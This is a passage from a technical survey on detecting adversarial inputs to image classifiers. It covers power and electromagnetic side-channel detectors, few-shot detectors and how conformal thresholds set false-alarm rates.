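A record of queries may contain private material, such as scans that a hospital sends to a hosted model. Chen and colleagues give privacy as one reason for storing encodings instead of whole images. An encoding still preserves some of an image's content, since similar images must have similar encodings. Blacklight's hashes reveal less, but an operator who has the secret value can still check whether a particular image was among the queries.

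Deleting records sooner protects users but also helps a patient attacker. On CIFAR-10, the fastest attack that Li and colleagues tested needed an average of 1,092 storage periods if the attacker paused at each alarm until the operator cleared the record. That is about three years with daily deletion, but about 45 days with hourly deletion.

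## Can hardware measurements stand in for model internals?

A firm that runs a sealed model on its own device can't read the model's activations, but it can measure the power the chip uses to compute them. A digital circuit draws extra current when its bits switch between 0 and 1, and which bits switch depends partly on the numbers it is processing. Two inputs that cause different activations can therefore produce slightly different power traces, even if the chip runs the same instructions for both.

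In laboratory tests, power traces were enough to detect nearly all attacks on small models. But each detector depends on a baseline from one particular device and model, and there is little evidence of how well it works once the device has warmed up or aged.

### How AdvScan works

AdvScan, the detector that Paul and Zuzak designed, uses a 10-ohm resistor in the power line of a microcontroller, a small single-chip computer. The voltage across the resistor is proportional to the current, and a converter turns it into a series of numbers. Before using the detector, the firm builds a baseline for each class:

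1. It runs 101 clean inputs of that class and records the power trace of the model's final layer for each one. In a trial with one attacked image, this layer showed the clearest difference from clean inputs.
2. A filter keeps only the part of each trace within 10 kHz of 26.25 MHz, a frequency at which all the traces had a strong peak.
3. The firm picks one filtered trace at random as the template for the class.
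4. It calculates the correlation between the template and each of the other 100 traces.

For traces a and b, the correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

where ā and b̄ are the averages of the two traces. It is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly.

When a new input arrives, AdvScan filters its trace and correlates it with the template for the class the model predicted. For example, if the model labels an attacked picture of a cat "frog", AdvScan compares its trace with those of clean frog pictures. It raises an alarm if the correlation differs too much from the 100 clean values.

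A single unfiltered trace is too noisy to distinguish attacked inputs from clean ones. In a preliminary experiment, Paul and Zuzak averaged 150 traces from clean inputs and 150 from attacked ones, and the two averages were visibly different. But an attacker may submit an input only once, so AdvScan filters the single trace instead. At 105 million samples per second, a recording covers frequencies up to 52.5 MHz, and the filter keeps a band only 20 kHz wide. If the noise is equally strong at all frequencies, the filter removes about 99.96% of its power, compared with 99.3% for averaging 150 traces.

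### The t-test

AdvScan decides whether a correlation is abnormal with a one-sample t-test:

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s / √n)

A sample of n values has average x̄ and standard deviation s, and μ₀ is the value the average is compared with. The test converts t into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance. AdvScan raises an alarm if the p-value is below 10⁻⁵.

The result depends heavily on what n stands for. Suppose the 100 clean correlations have an average of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and a new input has a correlation of 0.88. With n = 100, t is 0.02/0.002 = 10, which raises an alarm, although about a third of clean inputs would lie at least this far from the average. Used this way, the test would flag about 64% of all clean inputs, because it checks whether the new correlation is plausible as the clean average rather than as the value of a single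 clean input.

With n = 1, t is 1 and there is no alarm. An alarm then requires a difference of about 4.7 standard deviations, which in this example means a correlation below 0.81 or above 0.99. Paul and Zuzak describe the measurement of a new input as n = 1, and their results fit this version. A firm that passed its 100 clean values to a standard t-test program would get the other version.

The p-value also depends on clean correlations following a bell curve. Paul and Zuzak found no significant departure from a bell curve in samples of 60 or more. But 100 values are far too few to check how often a one-in-100,000 event occurs, so the actual false-alarm rate could be quite different from 10⁻⁵.

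A model with ten classes needs 1,010 clean traces, and one with a thousand classes needs 101,000. Paul and Zuzak took their clean inputs from the model's training set. A licensee usually doesn't have that set and would have to collect its own examples of every class.

### Results on two microcontrollers

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan with three small models: a three-layer network for MNIST, a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, and DS-CNN for recognising spoken commands. They attacked these with FGSM, PGD and three versions of C&W that measure the size of the change to the input differently. The table shows how many attacks AdvScan missed, out of all the clean and attacked inputs in each test.

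| Microcontroller | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Spoken commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F303RC | 4 of 46,000 | 7 of 46,000 | 15 of 67,200 |
| STM32L562RE | 2 of 46,000 | 3 of 46,000 | 9 of 67,200 |

In total, AdvScan missed 40 attacks in 318,400 test inputs and raised no false alarms.

Running the model and the detector on the same microcontroller took about 2.6 milliseconds per input, compared with about 1 millisecond for the model alone. The firm can hold back each answer until the check finishes. It can also release answers immediately and analyse the traces on a second board, but then an alarm may come after the device has acted on a wrong answer. Paul and Zuzak estimate that a second board would take between 13 and 871 milliseconds, depending on the connection.

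### Why the figures may be optimistic

In the experiments, trigger signals marked the start and end of the final layer, which a sealed program may not provide. Paul and Zuzak suggest finding the layer by its recurring pattern in the trace, but their results come from recordings with triggers. Traces must be aligned very precisely because such a narrow filter turns a 48-microsecond trace into nearly a pure wave, with four samples per cycle. Shifting one of two identical waves by a single sample, or less than 10 nanoseconds, lowers their correlation from 1 to about 0.

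The sampling rate matters too. The microcontrollers' built-in converters take about 5 million samples per second, too few to record a 26.25 MHz wave faithfully. The external converter is about 20 times faster. Paul and Zuzak don't give separate detection rates for the built-in and external converters, so the figures may hold only for the external one.

They also don't say how many of the 318,400 inputs were clean. One possible breakdown is that each class had 100 clean inputs, plus ten attacked inputs for every combination of a wrong class and one of the 50 attack settings. This gives exactly 46,000 inputs for ten classes and 67,200 for twelve. If this is right, only about 2% of the inputs were clean. Clean tests without an alarm can only put an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

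A model's ordinary mistakes could also cause false alarms. If a model classifies a clean image of a cat as a frog, AdvScan compares the image's trace with those of frogs, just as it would after an attack. A ResNet-20 normally misclassifies some clean CIFAR-10 images, yet AdvScan raised no false alarms. Either it doesn't flag such mistakes, or the clean test inputs included few or none of them. If the latter, a firm should expect more false alarms in normal use.

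For FGSM and PGD, ε ranged from 0.01 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01. With pixel values from 0 to 1, seven of the ten settings exceed the common budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). C&W has no fixed budget, so its results are better evidence that AdvScan can detect small changes.

To show that attacks cause abnormal activations, Paul and Zuzak altered pictures of zeros so that the model labelled them "6". The resulting activations were far from the average for clean zeros, but those of an ordinary six would be too. They would have to compare the altered zeros with clean sixes to show that the attack itself causes abnormal activations.

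Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that ageing or a change in operating conditions can cause false alarms, and a new device or model needs a new baseline. They report no tests at different temperatures. Bouhlal and Brust, in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, encountered this problem on a small computer designed for AI in vehicles and drones. They first processed all the images of one type before starting the next, but the readings changed as the graphics processor warmed up and the memory filled. A detector trained on such data could learn to recognise a warm processor instead of an attack, so they then alternated clean and attacked images. Paul and Zuzak don't describe the order of their recordings.

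AdvScan's evaluation included an attacker who knew its threshold and could see its p-values. This attacker only weakened an ordinary attack step by step until the alarm stopped, and by then the input no longer fooled the model in any trial. The AdvScan paper gives the number of trials as 20,500 in one place and 500 in another. The evaluation didn't cover an attacker who searches for an input that both fools the model and produces a normal power trace.

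### EMShepherd: electromagnetic traces

Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2023), in *EMShepherd*, use a probe near the chip to record its electromagnetic emissions, so the firm doesn't have to alter the power line. They tested the method on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, which they had set up to run neural networks. The detector works as follows:

1. It splits each trace into segments, which correspond to parts of the model's computation, and converts each segment into a spectrogram, an image of how the strength of each frequency changes over time.
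2. A separate neural network for each segment uses the spectrogram to estimate which class the input belongs to.
3. The detector joins the scores from all these networks into one list.
4. A VAE, the kind of network that Gao and colleagues used to rebuild images, tries to rebuild the list. There is one VAE for each class, trained on lists from clean inputs of that class, and the detector uses the one for the class that the examined model predicted. A large error raises an alarm.

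For example, if an attack makes the model label a sandal "trouser", some segments may still produce scores typical of a shoe. The VAE for trousers has never learned to rebuild such a list of scores. The estimates in step 2 don't need to be very accurate for this to work. On Fashion-MNIST, most of the networks were right 23% to 70% of the time.

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, EMShepherd detected an average of 91% of PGD inputs and 94% of C&W inputs on Fashion-MNIST. For most target classes it detected nearly every attack, but it detected only 66% to 75% of those that made the model answer "T-shirt" or "shirt". The model also tends to confuse these garments on unaltered images. An attacker who can choose the wrong answer could therefore have a much better chance of avoiding detection by picking one of these classes.

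A further experiment suggests that EMShepherd responds more to wrong answers than to perturbations. Ding and colleagues retrained the examined model on FGSM inputs to make it resistant to them. EMShepherd then caught all the C&W inputs, which still fooled the model, but flagged only 5.1% of the FGSM inputs.

EMShepherd, like AdvScan, trains only on clean traces, although Paul and Zuzak write that it learns to distinguish clean traces from adversarial ones. It needs far more traces than AdvScan does. Ding and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training, or tens of thousands of images. EMShepherd also takes 169 milliseconds to reach a decision after the model finishes. It needs a fast oscilloscope, because lowering the sampling rate from 2 GHz to 1 GHz cut the accuracy of the network for the first segment from 65% to 32%.

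Neither detector needs access to the input. A hospital could let an outside firm monitor a diagnostic device without sharing any scans with the firm, although the firm would learn the model's answers. Ding and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it extremely hard to control the emissions, but they didn't test this.

### Sensors inside the device

In *UniGuard*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang put a voltage sensor on the same FPGA as the model and train one neural network to recognise several kinds of attack from the sensor's traces. Unlike AdvScan and EMShepherd, UniGuard needs traces from attacked inputs for training. On MNIST, it recognised 92.1% of traces from adversarial inputs and from attempts to copy the model through queries, and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean traces. The FGSM attack used ε = 0.5, a far larger perturbation than usual.

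Detection fell to 62.6% in a test with DeepFool and a new copying method, neither of which was in the training data. Moving the sensor to another part of the chip reduced overall accuracy to between 41% and 48%. Adding some training traces from the new positions raised it to between 70% and 91%. Yan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how the detector worked, and after 65,536 queries almost none of the adapted inputs passed as clean. A licensee can install such a sensor only if it can change the FPGA's configuration, which a sealed device may not allow.

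Many devices already report their own temperature, power use and processor load. Bouhlal and Brust recorded these readings while a model searched satellite images for ships, and found them noisy and largely uninformative about attacks. They took readings every 10 milliseconds, whereas AdvScan's external converter takes more than a million samples in that time.

Another option is to use hardware performance counters, which count processor events such as cache misses, when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. *AdvHunter* (2024) describes a detector that combines these counts with the model's labels, and Paul and Zuzak list its accuracy as 98.74%. Earlier results summarised by Bouhlal and Brust are less consistent. In one experiment, cache misses gave an accuracy of up to 99.25%, while in another, processor counters showed no reliable pattern for FGSM attacks at ε = 0.01.

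### Models in a data centre

A customer who uses a model over the internet can't take any of these measurements, because the resistor, probe or sensor has to be at the chip. Ding and colleagues exclude hosted models from their method.

Even an auditor allowed into the data centre could have trouble matching a power trace to a single input, because servers often process several customers' inputs together. The provider could run one input at a time on a separate machine for the auditor, but it has the weights, so it could more easily record the activations directly.

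## How can a detector be built from a few dozen examples?

Many detectors need hundreds or thousands of images, but an auditor or a small hospital may have only a few dozen clean images and no attacked ones.

Attacking those few images produces training examples, but the detector may later encounter an attack it was not trained on, so researchers have also looked for ways to train detectors to recognize a new attack from a handful of examples.

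### Fifty images and the model's gradients

Zhou and Patel allow the defender about 50 of the network's training images. The defender may not retrain or alter the network or use a second one. An owner who keeps the training set private, perhaps because it contains patients' CT scans, might still release that many images to an investigator. In federated learning, volunteers could supply them.

The method makes up for missing data, but it requires the network's gradients, so an auditor with only API access can't use it.

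The idea behind it is local linearity. Close to an input x, a network's output for class n is roughly

f_n(x + δ) ≈ f_n(x) + δ · ∇f_n(x)

If the network were exactly linear, this would hold for every δ, and the gradient ∇f_n would be the same everywhere. The more the function curves, the more the gradient changes from one point to the next. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial inputs on networks behaving almost linearly. Zhou and Patel add the conjecture that a network behaves more linearly around an attacked input than around a clean one. Their detector checks this by running a short attack of its own:

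1. It finds the class that the network considers least likely for the input.
2. It runs BIM for T = 6 steps to make that class even less likely. Each step changes pixel values by 2/255, and the total change stays within 8/255. This gives seven points, counting the input itself.
3. At each point it computes the gradient of every class's output. Together these gradients form the Jacobian, a table with one row for each class and one column for each input value.
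4. For each class, it computes the cosine similarity between the gradients at every two points, which gives a table of seven rows and seven columns. It keeps the table with the highest average.
5. It fits the curve A·exp(−|i − j|/σ) to that table, where i and j are the numbers of the two points. A is the height of the curve, and σ measures how slowly the similarity falls as the points get further apart.
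6. An SVM classifies the pair (A, σ) as clean or attacked.

Suppose one input gives A = 1 and σ = 2. Gradients one step apart then have a similarity of about 0.61, and gradients three steps apart about 0.22. If another input gives A = 0.9 and σ = 10, the similarities are 0.81 and 0.67. The second input is more likely to have been attacked, since attacks raise σ and lower A.

An attacked input gives more consistent gradients because the detector continues an attack that has already begun. BIM and PGD reduce the network's confidence in the correct class, often until that class is the least likely of all. The detector then pushes the least likely class down further, in a region where the network is already close to linear. With a clean input, the same six steps start a new attack from a region where the gradient still changes a lot. Zhou and Patel also ran 48 steps from clean images and found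 that the gradients became more alike as the attack went on. Random noise in place of BIM didn't produce this pattern. The evidence is experimental, and Zhou and Patel offer no proof that the pattern must occur.

A few dozen images can be enough because the SVM only has to draw a boundary between points in a plane. Zhou and Patel trained a separate SVM for each of four attack budgets, using 50 clean images and their BIM versions. They caution that ten images of each kind may be too few, and report little improvement beyond about 200 in total. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget runs all four SVMs and raises an alarm if any of them flags the image.

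### How many attacks it catches

The table gives detection rates for BIM on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, and on ResNet-152 and a Swin Transformer with ImageNet. The Swin Transformer, like ViT-L/16, works on patches of an image. For comparison, Zhou and Patel retrained the natural scene statistics detector of Kherchouche and colleagues on the same number of images.

| Attack budget | ResNet-18: gradients | ResNet-18: scene statistics | ResNet-152: gradients | ResNet-152: scene statistics | Swin: gradients | Swin: scene statistics |
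|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 19.1% | 13.7% | 16.2% |
| 8/255 | 32.3% | 0.0% | 20.5% | 39.6% | 77.3% | 42.4% |
| 16/255 | 79.2% | 0.1% | 91.6% | 47.2% | 97.9% | 47.5% |
| Unknown to the defender | 30.9% | 0.5% | 30.6% | 41.6% | 49.1% | 44.2% |

At 8/255, the gradient method's false-alarm rates were 1.5% on ResNet-18, 1.4% on ResNet-152 and 2.0% on Swin. No false-alarm rate in the table's experiments exceeded 2.5%. On ResNet-18 at 2/255 and 4/255, the method raised no false alarms because its SVM classified every image as clean, including the attacked ones.

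At the common budget of 8/255, the method is useful on Swin but misses most attacks on the two ResNets. Zhou and Patel explain that Swin changes from non-linear to linear behaviour in fewer steps than the other networks. A defender can't assume that another model will behave like Swin, and would have to attack some spare clean images to find out.

Scene statistics did better than the gradient method at small perturbation budgets on ImageNet, and also at 8/255 on ResNet-152. They levelled off below 50%, while the gradient method kept improving as the budget grew. On CIFAR-10 they failed almost completely, although Kherchouche and colleagues had reported catching every PGD input on that dataset after training on 2,000 images. The attack settings differ, but too little training data is a likely reason, because an SVM with 18 measurements needs more examples than one with two. CIFAR-10 images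 also have far fewer pixels for estimating the statistics. A defender with access to the weights could run both detectors on larger images.

The SVMs were trained only on BIM inputs, so Zhou and Patel also tested them on related attacks. On Swin at 8/255, the gradient method detected 72.7% of inputs from PGD, 63.3% from MIM, which adds momentum, and only 32.6% from APGD, which adjusts its step size during the attack. On ResNet-152, it detected 18.8% for PGD, 4.7% for MIM and 11.3% for APGD.

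### Attacks that leave no trace in the gradients

The method detects an attack reliably only if the attack takes many steps and follows the gradient of the examined network. The attack must also use the same loss as the detector's BIM steps, measure its budget in the same norm, and lower the score of a class related to the one the detector picks. Zhou and Patel tested these conditions by changing the attack. The rates below are for a defender who doesn't know the attack's budget.

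| Input | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images (false alarms) | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| BIM | 30.9% | 30.6% | 49.1% |
| BIM with an ℓ2 budget | 49.9% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| BIM with a different loss | 2.1% | 18.9% | 27.5% |
| FGSM | 3.4% | 18.6% | 27.1% |
| C&W | 1.2% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| DI-FGSM, prepared on a substitute | 2.2% | 3.5% | 8.2% |
| Square | 1.6% | 2.1% | 10.2% |
| Uniform random noise | 1.8% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

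C&W and Square inputs set off alarms about as often as clean images did, except that the rate for Square on Swin was 10.2%. Uniform random noise produced the same rate on Swin, so those alarms are poor evidence that the method recognises Square. The DI-FGSM result matters most to outsiders, because an attacker without the weights is likely to prepare inputs on a substitute model, and the gradients of the examined network then show little sign of the attack.

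The detection rate depends on the number of steps even for BIM. On CIFAR-10, apparently at 16/255, it fell from 79.2% with 100 steps to 64.1% with 25, 33.1% with 10 and 7.1% with 5. Ten steps still reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.2%, so an attacker who stops after ten steps just to save computing time would avoid most alarms without knowing about the detector.

The narrow conditions help an investigator because an alarm also suggests how the attacker worked. Zhou and Patel used the detector to separate BIM, PGD and their relatives from nine other attacks, and it was right 70.2% to 74.7% of the time. That is only modestly better than answering "other" every time, which would have been right 64.3% of the time because nine of the 14 sets of test images came from the other attacks.

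The detector can sometimes also recover the correct label. When it flags an input, it replaces the network's prediction with the least likely class, which may have ranked first before the attack. On Swin, this raised accuracy on BIM inputs at 8/255 from 0% to 74.0%. On ResNet-152, accuracy stayed at 0% because the least likely class was related to the correct one but not identical.

The method will probably also fail on models that were trained on attacked images to make them robust. Zhou and Patel found that two such ResNet-50 models behaved almost linearly around clean images as well as attacked ones, which left hardly any difference for the SVM to learn.

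### The cost of a Jacobian

Computing each row of the Jacobian takes one backward pass through the network, from one class's output to the input. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a Jacobian takes 1,000 backward passes, and the detector needs seven Jacobians per image. Those 7,000 passes are about 70 times as many as a 100-step BIM attack uses. Because of the computation required, Zhou and Patel tested only 512 ImageNet images.

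CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the method needs much less computation. One Jacobian for ResNet-18 took 0.187 seconds on an Nvidia Titan Xp graphics card, so seven would take about 1.3 seconds. That would be acceptable for an investigator with a few hundred suspicious images, but too slow for a camera that has to react immediately.

Zhou and Patel argue that computing time also protects the detector, because an attacker who wants to keep the gradients inconsistent has to work with second derivatives. They estimate that this takes more than four hours for a single CIFAR-10 image. The estimate assumes that the attacker computes complete matrices of second derivatives, but standard software can calculate the products an attacker needs without building those matrices, so the attack could take far less time. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that switching to a different kind of attack is simpler still.

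### Learning to learn a new attack

When a new attack appears, a defender may have only one or two examples of it. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *MetaAdvDet*, treat this as a problem of meta-learning, which means training a network so that it can later learn a new task from very little data. They use two copies of a small network with three convolutional layers:

1. They create thousands of small tasks. Each contains clean images and images from one known attack, divided into a support set for learning and a query set for testing.
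2. The second network copies the weights of the first, the master network, and trains for 12 updates on the support set. This may hold just one clean and one attacked image.
3. They test the copy on the query set, which has 70 other images, and compute the gradient of its errors.
4. After 30 tasks, they add up the gradients and use the sum to update the master network. Then the process starts again with new tasks.
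5. To detect a new attack, the defender copies the finished master network and trains the copy for 20 updates on one or five images of each kind.

The master network is trained to give starting weights from which a few updates should be enough to detect an unknown attack. Ordinary training instead optimizes the weights for known attacks.

Ma and colleagues trained on nine attacks and tested on five others, including DeepFool and an attack that slightly bends the image. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number:

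F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Clean images are the positive class, so precision is the share of accepted images that are clean, and recall is the share of clean images that the detector accepts.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, one example | MetaAdvDet, one example | Ordinary training, five examples | MetaAdvDet, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.536 | 0.685 | 0.643 | 0.791 |
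| MNIST | 0.797 | 0.987 | 0.808 | 0.993 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.744 | 0.848 | 0.850 | 0.944 |

If half of the test images are clean, a detector that accepts everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives a baseline F1 score of 0.667. MetaAdvDet's 0.685 on CIFAR-10 is barely above that. With five examples it does clearly better, scoring 0.920 on the attack that bends images and 0.735 on NewtonFool, another of the five attacks.

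The count of "one" or "five" examples also excludes most of the data, which is about 400,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images from the nine training attacks. The finished detector takes only an image as input, so a defender can run it without access to the examined model, but someone has to produce those images first.

One way to build a detector from a few examples is to train it first on attacks against a substitute model. MetaAdvDet was trained on attacks against a ResNet-10 and tested on the same types of attack against a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.832 with one example and 0.902 with five. Those examples, used for the detector's final updates, came from the ResNet-18, so a defender would still need a few real attacks on the target model.

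Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Generalization in Few-Shot Learning for Detecting Unknown Adversarial Examples*, keep the small tasks but replace the final training with a comparison of distances. A deeper network, based on ResNet-10, turns each image into a list of features. The detector averages the features of the one or five clean examples to get a clean prototype, and does the same for the attacked examples. It then computes

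p(clean) = exp(−d₀) / (exp(−d₀) + exp(−d₁))

where d₀ and d₁ are the squared distances from a new image to the clean and the attacked prototype. If d₀ is 0.25 and d₁ is 2.25, the probability that the image is clean is 0.88.

A single attacked image may not be typical of attacked images, so Liu and colleagues adjust the prototypes using a batch of unlabelled images. The detector provisionally assigns the images to the two groups, moves the prototypes towards the centres of those groups, and repeats. Liu and colleagues report better results than earlier few-shot methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and good results on part of ImageNet against AutoAttack and another recent combination of attacks.

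The batches in these experiments contain equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The Sinkhorn algorithm, which makes the provisional assignments, divides each batch in proportions fixed beforehand. In ordinary use, perhaps one image in a thousand is an attack, so a detector set to divide batches evenly would raise many false alarms. The method therefore suits an investigator with a folder of suspicious images better than an operator who screens every input.

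### A linear classifier on a public encoder

Moayeri and Feizi, in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, avoid training a large network for the purpose. Their detector, SimCat, uses SimCLR, a public encoder trained without labels to give two altered versions of the same picture similar embeddings. The encoder turns an image x into a list of 2,048 numbers, φ(x), and the detector raises an alarm if

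w · φ(x) + b > 0

The defender trains only the weights w and the constant b, 2,049 numbers in all, and leaves the encoder unchanged. Training is quick and has a single best solution, so the result doesn't depend on the starting values.

Moayeri and Feizi chose SimCLR because of a study in which people judged whether a clean and an attacked image looked different. The further apart the two images' embeddings were, the more often people noticed the change, with a correlation of 0.854 across seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The embeddings thus shift by roughly comparable amounts under many kinds of change, whereas pixel distances vary greatly between kinds of attack.

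The table gives the detector's accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, where guessing would give 50%. SVHN is a set of small photographs of house numbers. For ImageNet, a single detector had to recognise eight attacks, so training it on five examples of each took 40 attacked images and 40 clean ones.

| Attacked examples of each type | SVHN: PGD, ℓ∞ | SVHN: PGD, ℓ2 | ImageNet: eight attacks |
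|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.3% | 63.3% | – |
| 5 | 82.5% | 71.9% | 68.5% |
| 10 | 88.5% | 75.0% | 71.5% |
| 25 | 92.4% | 81.7% | 74.3% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 85.7% | 76.5% |
| 100 | – | – | 79.2% |

The abstract reports over 85% accuracy on SVHN with five pairs of images, but the detailed results give 82.5%. Either figure is high for ten training images. The same linear classifier was 13.9 percentage points less accurate on an ordinary ResNet50 encoder trained with labels.

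On ImageNet the results are too weak for routine screening. If the detector errs equally often on clean and attacked images, an accuracy of 79.2% means a false-alarm rate of about 21%. Moayeri and Feizi report accuracy at a single threshold, so their figures don't show how many attacks the detector would catch at a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%, the rates at which Zhou and Patel measured their detector.

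In their tests on unseen attacks, a few examples of several attacks made a better training set, on average, than many examples of one. Detectors trained on 100 examples of one attack had an average accuracy of 64.7% on the other seven. With just five examples of each of seven attacks, 35 in total, the average accuracy on the remaining attack was 66.5%, and with 20 of each it was 71.1%. Variety didn't help with C&W, however, where detectors trained on the other seven attacks were right only about 51% of the time.

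SimCat never queries the examined model, so an auditor without access to that model could train the detector on images made by attacking a substitute. Moayeri and Feizi didn't test whether a detector trained on attacks against one model works as well on attacks against another. A4D avoids this problem by computing its weights from clean images alone.

A defender may also have no images from the model's training set. *DAD* (2022) proposes a "data-free" defence for this case. But Zhou and Patel list it among methods whose auxiliary networks need a large amount of data, so "data-free" may not mean that it needs no images of any kind.

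### Choosing which attacks to train on

*AED-PADA* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also addresses unseen attacks. It reports that detectors trained on one attack often work on BIM, PGD and C&W but do badly on more recent attacks. Training on more attacks chosen at random may not help, because several of them may leave nearly the same traces.

AED-PADA therefore selects its training attacks. An encoder first learns to place images from the same attack close together and images from different attacks far apart, regardless of what the images show. The method then measures how much the attacks overlap and groups them into clusters. It picks one attack from each cluster so that the chosen attacks together cover as much of the range of features as possible.

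In a second stage, the detector adapts to the new attack using labelled images from the chosen attacks and unlabelled images from the new one. It learns features that are distributed similarly in both sets, so that a boundary learned from known attacks should also hold for the new one. It draws these features from an image's frequencies as well as its pixels. Peng and colleagues report that the method generalises better than earlier detectors, particularly when perturbations are very small.

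The defender only needs to know enough about the examined model to produce the training attacks, and could use a substitute model for that. But the method requires far more than a few dozen images. It also works best when the defender has already collected some inputs from the new attack, even unlabelled ones. An operator who stores inputs might have these, but an auditor who examines a model before its release would not.

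### Moving a detector to a new model

A detector that reads a model's activations may stop working when the owner replaces the model, because the new one represents images differently. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) is designed to keep part of the old detector. Its detector condenses the activations at four depths of the network into four lists of 128 numbers. A graph network, which learns from the relations between the lists, then predicts whether the image is clean.

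For a new model, they leave the graph network unchanged and train only the parts that feed it. Each image passes through both the old and the new model. A small network R compares the two lists at each depth, v_old and v_new, and corrects the new one slightly:

v_corrected = v_new + 0.1 · tanh(R(v_new, v_old))

The tanh function keeps its result between −1 and 1, so no number changes by more than 0.1.

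Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested GraphRectify on three datasets and three changes of model, with attacks at 8/255 that targeted the classifier and the detector together. Without adaptation, the old detector had an average AUROC of 0.299, far worse than guessing. GraphRectify reached 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new model.

The advantage disappeared when data were scarce. With 1% of the available training images, GraphRectify had an AUROC of 0.764, compared with 0.789 for the detector trained from scratch. The result closest to a few dozen examples comes from STL-10, a set of photographs with 13,000 labelled images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used 70% of these for training, so 1% of the training set is about 90 images. With that many, GraphRectify scored 0.564, little better than guessing, and the detector trained from scratch scored 0.727. On SVHN, where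 1% is about 700 images, GraphRectify scored higher, with 0.903 against 0.771.

GraphRectify also needs more access than any other method in this section. The defender must have labelled images, read the activations of both models, and compute gradients to produce the training attacks. The defender must also keep the old model running, because the detector compares the two models on every new image. A company can meet these conditions when it upgrades its own classifier, but not when it licenses the classifier from a vendor that replaces the model and gives no access to the internals of either version.

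## How many false alarms will there be, and can a small sample tell?

An outsider can set a detector's threshold using only clean inputs. But with just 50 of them, the actual false-alarm rate may be anywhere from almost zero to above 5%. When attacks are rare, even a 1% rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

### Setting a threshold from clean scores

The usual method is to run the detector on n clean inputs and place the threshold near the top of their scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a precise version of this. For a detector that gives suspicious inputs high scores, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

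p(x) = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1)

Suppose an auditor has 50 clean images, and two of them score at least as high as the new image. Then p is 3/51, or 5.9%. An auditor who raises an alarm when p is 5% or less would let this image pass.

If the new image is clean, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. Unlike AdvScan's t-test, this method doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve. But the clean and future inputs must be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. A traffic camera's daytime pictures are not exchangeable with its nighttime pictures.

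The auditor must use separate images to build the detector and to set its threshold. With 200 clean images, an auditor could use 100 to compute A4D's weights and the other 100 to set the threshold.

With n clean images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is about 2% for 50 images and 0.5% for 200. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% takes 999 images. AdvScan's level of 10⁻⁵ would take 99,999 clean power traces for each class instead of 101.

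### The rate that one auditor gets

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of clean images that an auditor might have collected. Each auditor has only one set and applies the threshold from that set to every later input.

Suppose the threshold is the highest score among 50 clean images. The true false-alarm rate exceeds x only if none of the 50 scores falls in the top fraction x of all clean scores, which has probability (1 − x)⁵⁰, so the rate follows a Beta(1, 50) distribution. Its average is 1/51, or about 2%, and half of all auditors get a rate below 1.4%. But (1 − x)⁵⁰ equals 0.05 when x is 5.8%, so one auditor in twenty gets a rate above that. With 10,000 clean images a day, that auditor gets more than 580 false alarms, compared with an average of about 196. The auditor can't tell this from the 50 images, because none of them scores above the threshold.

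| Clean images, with the highest score as threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Rate that one auditor in twenty exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 45.1% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

An auditor with more images can choose a lower threshold and get a more predictable false-alarm rate. If the threshold is the ℓ-th highest of n clean scores, the rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. With the fourth highest of 200 scores, the average rate is still 2%, but one auditor in twenty would get a rate above 3.8%, down from 5.8%. Bates and colleagues note that the relative spread shrinks only with the square root of nα, where α is the intended rate. Even with 1,600 clean inputs, a threshold meant to give 1% could easily give more than 1.5%.

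*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains how the same distribution gives the number of clean images an auditor needs for a chosen level of confidence. To be 95% sure that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, an auditor needs 59 images. A limit of 1% requires 299, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995, about three times as many as the average guarantee requires.

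Bates and colleagues also offer corrected p-values that are valid at every threshold for a chosen share of auditors, such as 90%. With 1,000 clean inputs, the correction raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.1% to 0.46%. With 50 clean inputs, the smallest possible corrected p-value is 8.8% by their formula, so an auditor who required a p-value of 5% or lower could never raise an alarm.

### Fifty images and ten classes

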